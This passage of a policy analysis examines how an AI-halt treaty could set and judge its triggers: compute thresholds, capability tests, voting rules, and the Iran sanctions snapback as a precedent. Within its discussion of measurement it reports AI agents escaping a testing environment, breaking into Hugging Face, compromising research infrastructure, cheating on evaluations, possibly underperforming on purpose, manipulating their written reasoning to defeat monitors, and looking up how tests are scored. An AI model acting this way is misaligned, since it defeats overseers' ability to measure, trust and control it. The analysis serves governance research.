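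To hold capability constant, the parties would have to lower the limit by the same factor. After three years of ordinary progress, a limit of 10^24 would fall to about 3.7 × 10^22, which 16 H100s could reach in about four weeks. The MIRI draft leaves clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored, so monitoring could miss training runs that reach the new limit. This is the main reason Scher and colleagues also want to restrict research into better algorithms.

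Progress can also come in sudden jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2 on its own. That equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, and inspectors might have had little warning of it.

Algorithmic progress may have been faster in 2026. McCandlish said that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the state of the art. The largest known training run of 2025, Grok 4's, used at least five times as much. McCandlish also said that much of the recent improvement in AI came from algorithms. If algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability fivefold each year, three years after a compute threshold was set, developers could match a model trained at the threshold with 1/125 of the compute.

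Grok 4 is a poor benchmark, though. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models of its time, and some people suspect that it lacked the algorithmic improvements other laboratories had made. So some of the fivefold gap reflects one developer's inefficiency rather than a year of progress. The comparison still shows that two models can differ fivefold in compute without differing much in ability.

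A second sign comes from OpenAI's published figures on how well its models predict text after pre-training. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error on a test set drawn from OpenAI's own code had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025. Faster improvement can come from more compute as well as better algorithms, and Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that broader measures of ability did not speed up to match. It is therefore safer to treat the threefold estimate as a low figure for 2026 than to replace it with a precise higher one.

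Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for large developers. This tenfold cut offsets about two years of threefold annual progress. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone had left the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models, outside the rules. He also expected the cut to affect Anthropic more than most developers, which makes the recommendation harder to dismiss as self-interest.

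In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called Anthropic's disclosure bad news for agreements that rely on compute verification, because smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be dangerous. Another user replied that the statement covered most but not all of the year's Claude models, so the strongest may well have used more than 10^26. The reply is fair, but a limit set just above 10^26 would still have let through models that had recently led the field.

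Three other changes raise capability without raising the count much, or at all:

- Developers now do more of the work after pre-training. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less total compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5 because it put its effort into post-training, according to Epoch AI, and GPT-5 still set a new state of the art. An inspector watching only the total would have thought that OpenAI had gone backwards.
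- A model can spend more computation on each answer, trying several approaches and checking its work. This improves the results, but it happens after training, so none of it enters the total. It is also becoming cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a fixed level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the level.
- A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. If the strong model took 10^27 FLOP and the small one takes 10^25, the small one inherits some of the strong one's ability, but only 10^25 appears in its count. The parties could add the first model's compute to the second's total, but they would have to know where the training data came from.

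Radar Digital's report on Anthropic's data shows how much post-training can add to a model's capabilities. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were nearly identical at predicting text but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's o3 scored 149 on the same index, against 137 for GPT-4.5, although GPT-4.5 was better at predicting text. The companies measured prediction on different data, and the index combines results from different test set-ups, so comparisons between the two companies' models are rough.

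Both treaty drafts allow for drift by including a way to change the thresholds. Miotti's calls for a conference at least once a year to review them. In the MIRI draft, the technical body can lower a threshold at once in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both accept it. This would work if both states wanted the limit, but in a one-sided bet, the state that would lose from a lower threshold would veto it.

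Writing a schedule for lowering the trigger into the treaty would avoid the veto. If the trigger started at 10^28 and fell by two-thirds each year, while the largest runs grew fivefold a year from 10^27, the runs would reach the trigger after about ten months instead of seventeen. But the states would then have to agree at signing on how fast algorithms will improve, which is one of the questions they disagree on.

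### What is left to bet on

Compute is easier to forecast than capability because companies plan it years ahead. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and that a very large data centre takes about two years to build. Anyone who can see the construction sites can therefore estimate how large a training run the owners will be able to carry out.

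Growth could slow. Part of it has come from longer runs, which have lengthened by about 1.4 times a year and may reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027, as Epoch AI calculates. Without that contribution, fivefold growth would become about 3.6-fold. A gloomier forecaster might expect runs to grow only as fast as sales of computing power, which rise about 2.5-fold a year. Starting from 10^27 at the end of 2026, the forecasts give these waiting times in years:

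| Line (FLOP) | Fivefold growth | 3.6-fold growth | 2.5-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10^29 | 2.9 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 10^30 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 7.5 |

The optimist and the pessimist differ by only about a year on when someone will cross 10^28, but the advisers in the imagined treaty differed by eighteen years on when AI would run a laboratory. Two governments could easily agree that a 10^28 run will happen in 2028 or 2029 and still disagree completely about whether the resulting model will be dangerous.

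This makes a one-sided bet hard to arrange. In the earlier example, such a bet worked only if one state thought the trigger at least 1.67 times as likely as the other did. If the two states put the chance of a 10^28 run within five years at 95 and 85 percent, the ratio is only about 1.1, and no payment is acceptable to both.

A compute trigger also fails to produce a compromise between states that both want a halt if the danger is real. In the earlier example of such a halt, suppose both states think a 10^28 run is 95 percent likely whether or not the capability arrives. The trigger then works much like a ban whose start date is uncertain by a few months. The triggered halt is worth about +32 to the early-expecting state and −13 to the late-expecting one, close to the +34 and −14 they expected from an immediate halt. The late-expecting state still refuses because it expects a loss.

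The states could set a higher threshold, one that their forecasts differ on. Training compute would reach 10^30 operations within five years under the forecast of fivefold growth, but not under the others. But the bet would then be about investment and construction, and a state could win it while being wrong about the danger.

The order of the forecasts could even reverse. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs do not grow much. A government that shared this view might expect the dangerous capability soon but the 10^28 run late or never, because nobody would need it. The more alarmed of the two parties would then have less use for a compute trigger.

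Governments and companies can also choose whether to cross the threshold. The largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. At the speeds in the MIRI draft, it could reach 10^28 FLOP in about eleven weeks if its owner used it for nothing else. A government that wanted the halt could pay for a run that large just to trigger it, even if it learned nothing from the run. A government that feared the halt could keep its companies just below the threshold and rely on better algorithms to compensate for the limit on compute.

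These problems with using compute as the trigger matter less if a test result starts the halt and compute only determines which runs must stop. Even then, at threefold progress a year, a compute limit fixed at signing would be 27 times too lenient if the halt began three years later. Drafters could instead tie the limit to the model that prompts the halt, for instance by stopping every run that uses more than a tenth of that model's compute. At the same rate of progress, that margin would last about two years before somebody could match the model without exceeding the limit.

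## Measured capability as the indicator

If a test result triggers the halt, as in the imagined treaty, the two states have to agree on the test. Developers and outside researchers already publish four kinds of measurement that the states might use: tests for particular dangerous abilities, the length of task a model can complete, indices that combine many tests, and the share of AI research that AI does. The results of all four are much easier to dispute than a count of operations.

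### What the candidates record

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model can do one harmful thing, such as break into a well-defended computer network. The result is usually a label on the developer's own scale. In early September 2026, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026). This label has no error range, so a rival can't tell whether the model barely qualified.

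*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper in which METR introduced the time horizon, defines a model's 50 percent time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

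A treaty would have to specify a success rate as well as a task length. Suppose a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours then has an 80 percent horizon of 10 hours, because 80 percent success means odds of 4 to 1, which require a task a quarter as long. Its 95 percent horizon is about two hours.

The horizon has grown quickly. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that it would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of exceeding about 40. By March METR had estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). In November METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now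 Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models could by then complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months.

Given that pace, an error in the horizon translates into an error in the date when a trigger would fire. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. The horizons were less certain. A systematic error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between one person and another, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, or a little over four months of progress. Counting failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47 percent and bring the trigger forward by one to two months. The March interval for Opus 4.6 covers about 13 months of progress at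 the November pace.

The same multiple of a time horizon can be a small or a large step in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) refits the results for 228 tasks and 26 models with a more flexible curve. Tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A threshold of "ten times today's horizon" could therefore be near or far, depending on where today's models sit on the curve.

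Epoch AI's index combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous best, and the top score had been rising by about 14 points a year. An index can stay in use longer than any single test, which suits a treaty that may have to last for decades, and it is harder to train a model to do well or badly on many tests than on one. But nobody knows at what score a model would become dangerous. Two models with the same score can also perform very differently on real work. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 roughly tie on the index, but when Epoch AI graded both on tasks from its own work, Astra averaged 65 percent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 (Hong 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

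### A trigger at 50 percent of AI research

The imagined treaty stops training once a model can run a laboratory's whole research programme for six months without help. A developer could hardly prove that a model can do this without letting the model do it, so negotiators might prefer a partial measure that companies already track. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 18 November 2026, gives one. OpenAI estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23 percent in March.

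If a treaty had set its threshold at 50 percent, the share would have reached it about five weeks after the October measurement. This assumes the share kept rising at its average pace since March.

The success rate of AI agents can rise because the mix of tasks changes, even if the agents don't improve. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of the time at complex code for running models. If researchers handed over only these two kinds of work, in proportions that gave a 46 percent success rate, shifting seven or eight tasks in every hundred from writing such code to monitoring would raise the rate to 50 percent with no improvement in the agents. The rate may also fall while the agents are getting better, if researchers come to trust them and give them harder work.

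The grader matters as much. In OpenAI's earlier post of September 2026, also called *Research acceleration*, an AI classifier judged the outcome of each task, OpenAI sorted the tasks by an estimate of how long a person would need, and the published success rates left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose a treaty body used this method, the classifier could not settle 20 of every 100 tasks, and agents completed 46 percent of the other 80. The success rate across all 100 tasks would be 37 percent if the uncertain tasks counted as failures and 57 percent if they counted as successes.

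The drafters would also have to decide whether human help disqualifies a result. In OpenAI's September data, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours involved human intervention. Allowing help would therefore more than double the success rate on tasks of that length, compared with a rule that excluded it.

Measured capability also depends on which company is measured. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam used internal data published by Google DeepMind and OpenAI to estimate the length of real tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time. He got about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times higher. A treaty that measured capability at the leading company in each country would be triggered sooner than one that used a national average. Outsiders can get the access this requires, at least on a voluntary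 basis. METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026* describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all of them American companies.

Epoch AI got a much lower result when it chose and graded the tasks itself. It gave six recent models work of the kind its own staff do, and Hong reports that none of them met the standard it expects of an employee on any task. In research, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for a first attempt and struggle to pick out the main findings. This result is compatible with OpenAI's figure, because OpenAI counted tasks that agents completed, while Epoch AI assessed whether the work was as good as an employee's. But even Epoch AI's results could meet or miss a 50 percent trigger depending on the scoring rule, since Astra's average grade was 65 percent although none of its work met the staff standard.

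OpenAI also published the agents' share of all working time in its research organisation, which had already passed 50 percent by the summer. In mid-August the agents worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour, or 76 percent of the total, but high-level planning was still a minimal part of what they produced.

| What "the share of AI research done by AI" could mean | Latest reading | Above 50 percent? |
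|---|---|---|
| Agents' share of working time at OpenAI | 76% | Yes |
| Monitoring of training runs that OpenAI's agents complete | 79% | Yes |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents complete | 46% | Not quite |
| Complex code for running models that OpenAI's agents complete | 25% | No |
| Epoch AI's tasks done to its staff standard | 0% | No |

### The dispute over Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic and METR already disagree about a trigger of this kind. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than twofold. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate in a private version was just below two, and the company acknowledged that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied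 a factor of 1.97.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a passage by Cotra, who now works at METR, saying that Anthropic seemed to have passed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

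METR also made its own estimate after its staff had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. A foreign government would not see Anthropic's latest internal models, and Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before they were included.

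The reading would also depend on how the trigger was worded. METR guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration, so AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 added to the old rate. If a treaty set its threshold at twice the old rate of progress, the reading would be 1.9 if it counted the whole speed-up and about 1.7 if it counted only the part due to AI.

Outsiders can check little of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations even for people who could read it. A rival state would want the material that Anthropic held back. Staff surveys are a poor substitute. In May, METR (2026) had judged that Anthropic's February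 report did not adequately support its conclusion on the same risk, partly because of problems with the sample size and framing of its staff survey.

### Why the readings go wrong

A test becomes less informative once it is too easy for the models being tested. The newsletter Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on the hardest versions of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles. A much more capable model could score only slightly higher. As METR's older tasks became too easy for newer models, its results came to depend more on how the analysts processed them. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut its time-horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. METR has since added longer tasks, but most of the human completion times for them are estimates.

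Models may also do better on published tasks than on new ones of the same kind. Mercor, a company that supplies expert-made data to AI developers, extended GDPval, a public set of professional tasks from 44 occupations. Five models scored between 79 and 86 percent on the original tasks and between 58 and 65 percent on the extended set. Fable 5 had the lowest score on the original tasks and the highest on the extended set. Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that public tests are unreliable, and its new tasks may be harder. Still, four of the five models would have crossed an 80 percent threshold on the original tasks, and none would have crossed it on the extended set.

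Testers can miss an ability because they don't get the best out of the model. The Remote Labor Index compares AI agents' work on freelance projects with that of a paid professional. The best agent matched the professional on 2.5 percent of projects when the index began. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. But the later tests used both newer models and stronger software tools, so the results don't show how much the older models could have done with the better tools. Testers can also miss an ability because they have too little computing power. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, put the computing power that companies use on their own models at something like 10,000 times what an outside user gets. A tester with ordinary computing power would miss an ability that appears only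 at that scale.

A model may also behave differently because it is being tested. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for this by having another AI read its written reasoning. METR concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, but also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the company's ability to rely on this method was "progressively diminishing", Kahn reports. Advanced models such as GPT-6 Astra can manipulate their written reasoning, and models sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any.

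Agents may also interfere with the grading. Kahn reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 had first broken out of a testing environment. According to its September post, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training on 20 July after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. An agent with such access could look up how its test is scored and get a high score without having the ability the test is meant to measure.

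### False alarms and missed crossings

These errors can bias results in either direction. Cheating, familiar questions and lenient graders make a model look more capable than it is, so they cause false alarms, in which the trigger fires before the dangerous capability exists. Weak tools, small budgets and models that hold back cause missed crossings, in which the capability exists but the trigger does not fire. A test that models have outgrown can cause either, depending on where the threshold is.

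In the one-sided bet, the late-expecting state loses 100 units in a false alarm, and nobody is protected. In a missed crossing, the early-expecting state doesn't get the halt it bargained for, worth 60, and its rival avoids a loss of 100. If both states want the halt when the danger is real, each loses 30 in a false alarm and forgoes a benefit of 50 in a missed crossing.

The two states will also interpret the same alarm differently. Suppose a test misses a real crossing 20 percent of the time and gives a false alarm 10 percent of the time when the capability is absent. If the early-expecting state was 80 percent sure before the test that the capability was present, and the late-expecting state was 20 percent sure, an alarm will raise their confidence to 97 percent and 67 percent. So in the one-sided bet, the state that loses most from the halt will also think there is a one-in-three chance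 that the halt is a mistake.

Even a state that isn't tempted to move the indicator has little reason to correct errors that favour it. A treaty could therefore have each state correct the errors that hurt it. The state that expects the milestone sooner would supply the best tools and a large computing budget, to bring out whatever ability the model has. The state that expects it later would write new questions and look for cheating. Each state would need access to the other's models, and neither could share its questions in advance.

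### A margin below the danger level

Drafters can reduce missed crossings by setting the threshold below the level they fear. Suppose both states agree that a time horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, would be dangerous, and treat the factor of 2.3 as the standard error of the measurement. If the threshold is also 160 hours, a model that has just reached the danger level has an even chance of measuring below it. A threshold of 70 hours cuts the chance of a miss to 16 percent, and one of 30 hours cuts it to about 2 percent.

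The lower thresholds would trigger the halt about four and nine months earlier on average if the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months. A state that expects the milestone to come late would see those months as a loss. The best models already have a measured horizon of about 40 hours, so a treaty with the 30-hour threshold would start the halt on the day it was signed, and that state would refuse it. Less precise measurement requires a larger margin, and a large enough margin turns the milestone into an immediate ban.

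Anthropic's early-warning threshold shows both the use and the limits of a margin. METR thought the company's models might have crossed the threshold while the risk was still low, which is the purpose of a margin. But the company and its reviewer still argued over whether the models had crossed it.

A developer may accept an early trigger more readily than a state would. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI moved Astra into more secure research environments on preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities. The company reported in a September post that the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in the following week, but that increases for other models offset about 85 percent of the drop. OpenAI could act on weak evidence partly because its chips remained useful for other work. Under the imagined treaty, every large run in both countries would stop,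 so a government would want better evidence before agreeing that the trigger had fired.

### Combining several indicators

Using several tests reduces errors if the tests fail for different reasons. Suppose a treaty uses three tests with independent errors, each with the error rates above. The treaty can trigger the halt when at least one test is positive, when at least two are, or only when all three are. The table gives the range of acceptable payments in the one-sided bet, assuming that the state with the shorter timeline values the halt at 60 only when the danger is real, while the halt costs its rival 100 either way.

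| Rule | Missed crossings | False alarms | Acceptable payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 10% | 24–38 |
| Any one of three | 0.8% | 27% | 42–48 |
| Two of three | 10% | 2.8% | 20–43 |
| All three | 49% | 0.1% | 10–25 |

A perfect test would allow payments between 20 and 48. Triggering the agreement only when at least two of three tests are positive comes closest to that range, because it reduces both false triggers and missed ones. Triggering it when any one test is positive protects the state that expects the milestone early so well that its rival demands almost as much as that state can pay.

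The gain from combining tests disappears if one cause affects every score. Three benchmarks of coding ability are worth little more than one, because a model that recognises tests and holds back will do so on all three, and weak tools will lower every score. It is better to combine different kinds of evidence, such as a time horizon measured by outside testers, company records of how fast research is moving, and finished work graded by experts. Of these, company records are the hardest for a rival to see.

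### Where the forecasts differ most

Capability leaves much more to bet on than training compute does. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The writer Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, projected from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with near-full automation plausible by the end of that year. Naam argues that the original *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, overstates real-world capability by a factor of more than 100.

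If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a hundredfold disagreement about today's models shifts a forecast by only about two years, so it can't explain the eighteen-year gap between the advisers in the imagined treaty. To be that far apart, the two sides must disagree about whether progress on tasks with checkable answers will carry over to work that needs judgment. Developers have improved models' coding and mathematics through reinforcement learning, because a computer can check the answers. The method is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm or hard to define, such as in choosing a research direction (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

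The evidence on models' judgment is thin, and both sides can use it. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff scored them. It found none of the designs good enough to use, which supports the state that expects advanced AI later. But Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been "clearly below the bar", which supports the state that expects it sooner. The tasks are few, and METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that judgment-laden work is "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

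The drafters therefore face a trade-off. The parties can measure a trigger based on checkable tasks fairly well, but two governments watching the same trend will probably make forecasts too similar for the one-sided bet. A trigger that requires judgment can leave their forecasts far enough apart for a deal, but a loss of 100 may then depend on whether a grader puts one model's work just above or just below the bar.

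## Who decides that the trigger has been met

A state that stands to lose 100 on a borderline grade will care who does the grading. The options for judge differ mainly in who can force a finding that the trigger has been met and who can block one.

### Five kinds of judge

| Judge | Who can force a finding | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| Either state alone | Either state | Nobody |
| Both states together | Neither state by itself | Either state |
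| Expert panel | Enough of its members | A large enough minority, or a state that withholds evidence |
| International agency | Its head or its governing board | A state that refuses to admit inspectors, or a bloc on the board |
| Automatic rule | Anyone who can push the indicator over the threshold | Anyone who can hold the indicator down or hide it |

An expert panel's finding depends heavily on who appoints its members. If two states each name two members and those four choose a fifth, the fifth decides whenever the four split by country. A state that fears the finding can also reject every candidate for the fifth seat, so the treaty needs to let an outsider fill the seat if it is still empty after a deadline.

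An international agency with permanent staff and its own inspectors depends less on the information governments choose to send. But governments still sit on its board, fund it and control access to their own laboratories. An automatic rule needs no vote, but if the halt starts when a training run passes 10^28 FLOP, somebody still has to accept the reported number as genuine.

### What the voting rule does

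Suppose that when a model has crossed the threshold, the state that would gain from the halt says so with probability 0.9, and the state that would lose says so with probability 0.4. Suppose also that when no model has crossed it, the gaining state claims a crossing with probability 0.3, and the losing state does so with probability 0.02.

If the two statements are independent, a treaty that requires both states to declare the crossing catches 0.9 × 0.4 = 36 percent of real crossings and gives a false alarm in 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6 percent of the cases without one. A treaty that lets either state declare it catches 1 − 0.1 × 0.6 = 94 percent of real crossings, but gives a false alarm in 1 − 0.7 × 0.98 = 31 percent of the cases without one.

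The states could also add a panel that recognises 80 percent of real crossings and gives false alarms 10 percent of the time. The table gives the range of acceptable payments in the one-sided bet when the states' forecasts are 80 and 20 percent. As before, the early-expecting state values the halt at 60 only if the danger is real, and the halt costs its rival 100 either way.

| Rule | Real crossings caught | False alarms | Acceptable payments |
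|---|---|---|---|
| Both states must declare | 36% | 0.6% | 8–17 |
| Gaining state decides alone | 90% | 30% | 42–43 |
| Either state may declare | 94% | 31% | 44–45 |
| Panel decides alone | 80% | 10% | 24–38 |
| Any two of the two states and the panel | 82% | 3.7% | 19–40 |

Letting either state declare the trigger met leaves almost no room for a deal, because false alarms account for more than half of the late-expecting state's expected losses. Requiring both to agree leaves room only for a deal in which the early-expecting state concedes little, since it would get its halt about one time in three. The two-of-three rule, which gives a panel the third vote, does best. The panel's vote matters only when the states disagree, so it adds few false alarms.

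Assuming independence makes little difference here. Two governments looking at similar evidence will tend to speak up in the same cases, but however closely their statements are linked, requiring statements from both catches between 30 and 40 percent of real crossings, and accepting a statement from either catches at least 90 percent.

The probabilities may change with the rule, because a losing state that knows its consent is indispensable has more reason to withhold it. If its chance of admitting a real crossing falls from 0.4 to 0.1, the rule requiring both states to agree catches only 9 percent of real crossings. The two-of-three rule still catches 75 percent, because the panel and the gaining state can outvote the losing state.

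### What happens when nobody decides

The default is the outcome if the judge makes no finding. Suppose the judge is a commission of the two states that acts only by consensus. The treaty could start the halt if the commission finds that a model has crossed the threshold, or start it at the next quarterly review unless the commission finds that no model has. With the same members holding the same opinions, the first wording catches 36 percent of real crossings and the second catches 94 percent, but the second also raises false alarms from 0.6 to 31 percent.

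Changing the membership usually has a smaller effect. Under the first wording, replacing the gaining state's representative with a neutral expert as accurate as the panel would lower the share the commission catches from 36 percent to 32. Replacing the losing state's representative instead would raise it to 72 percent, but the losing state would be unlikely to agree to that.

The default can affect the outcome even when every panel member is a neutral expert. Five experts with the panel's accuracy, judging independently, would catch 33 percent of real crossings if a halt required consensus. If blocking a halt required consensus, they would miss almost none but give false alarms 41 percent of the time. A simple majority of the five would catch 94 percent with false alarms under 1 percent, and the default would make no difference as long as everyone voted. But rivals rarely accept simple majorities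 on matters of security, and a boycott or an empty seat can leave the panel without all five votes.

The default also determines who gains from delay. Postponing a meeting helps the state that loses from a halt if the halt has to wait for a finding, but it helps the state that gains from a halt if the halt has already started.

Drafters must also decide who bears the burden of proof. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposed AI treaties, contrasts two positions. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will have to show that a model is dangerous, and recommends designing tests convincing enough to justify a pause. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would instead require developers to produce "affirmative evidence of safety".

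Assigning the burden of proof to either side could settle the matter before anyone examines a model. The review cites the British government's AI institute, which says evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. A treaty that made a state prove its models were below the threshold might therefore start the halt almost at once. If the accuser had to prove the danger, the halt would have to wait for a kind of experiment that nobody has run, such as a full trial of whether a model helps novices build a weapon. A state that expects the milestone late would refuse the first treaty, and a rival that expects it early would get little from the second.

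The standard of proof also affects whether the states agree. In the earlier example of an imperfect test, the same alarm left one state 97 percent sure that the capability was present and the other 67 percent sure. Both would have to accept that the trigger had been met if the treaty required only that a crossing be more likely than not, but only the first would if it required 90 percent confidence.

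Silence from the losing state is weak evidence, because a state with a reason to keep quiet will usually do so whether or not there is something to report. With the probabilities above, an outsider who began with 50 percent confidence in a crossing should move to 95 percent if the losing state admitted one, but only down to 38 percent if it said nothing. The treaty therefore has to specify what follows from silence.

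### The snapback of sanctions on Iran

In July 2015 Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and the UN Security Council agreed to lift its sanctions. Western governments wanted a way to restore the sanctions if Iran broke the deal, but Russia or China could veto an ordinary Council resolution to do so.

Resolution 2231, whose text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015), used different judges for ending the sanctions on Iran and for restoring them. The sanctions ended when the Security Council received a report from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. To bring them back, any state in the JCPOA, the 2015 Iran nuclear deal, could notify the Council of something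 it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".

The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member put one forward within 10 days, the Council's president had to do so. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day. This procedure is called the snapback.

Some diplomats described the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran as "reversing the power of the veto" (Sievers and Daws, 2020, *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran's nuclear programme*). A permanent member can normally veto sanctions, but here its veto would restore them, so a JCPOA member with a veto could restore them by itself. Russia and China could not stop the process. Only the state that had complained could call it off, by telling the Council within 30 days that the issue was resolved. Nobody had to prove that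 Iran had broken the deal. The Council said it intended to consider the views of the states involved and of an advisory board, but neither could block the outcome.

The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018, and on 20 August 2020 it demanded that UN sanctions on Iran return. It could point to the resolution, which lists the United States among the "JCPOA participants". Britain, France and Germany rejected the demand at once, according to DW's *UN rejects US push to 'snapback' Iran sanctions* (2020). Thirteen of the fifteen Council members wrote to the Council's president that a state that had left the deal could not use its procedure, according to the *September 2020 Monthly Forecast* (2020) from Security Council Report, an independent group that follows the Council. Indonesia, which held the presidency, replied that it could take no further action because the members disagreed.

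The drafters had left no way to vote down the sanctions on Iran, but had not said who would decide whether a notification was valid. An official could therefore block the procedure by not starting the countdown. The United States declared the sanctions restored in September 2020 anyway. Most governments ignored this, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021.

The European governments were slow to use a power they clearly had. In January 2020 they took a complaint to the JCPOA's dispute commission, which had 15 days to resolve it, but they extended that limit indefinitely. They went to the Council more than five years later.

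On 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution was due to expire, the three governments, which call themselves the E3, declared in a letter that Iran was in significant non-performance (E3 2025). They wrote that each was acting as a "participant State" to the JCPOA, which ruled out the objection raised in 2020. Russia and China instead proposed extending the resolution by six months, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Russia's *Foreign Ministry statement on the United Kingdom, Germany, and France’s unlawful actions* (2025) describes the letter only as something "presented as a notification".

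Only four Council members voted on 19 September to keep the sanctions lifted. The old resolutions came back into force on the evening of 27 September, New York time, according to a joint statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office. Iran, Russia and China declared the procedure "null and void" and said that Resolution 2231 had expired on 18 October. The E3 (2025) later wrote in reply that they had followed the resolution "to the letter".

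The reversed default worked as its drafters intended, producing a finding over the opposition of two permanent members, but it could not make those members accept the finding. Sanctions can still be partly effective when two large states ignore them, whereas a halt between two states fails if either ignores it.

### Japan's silence in 1938

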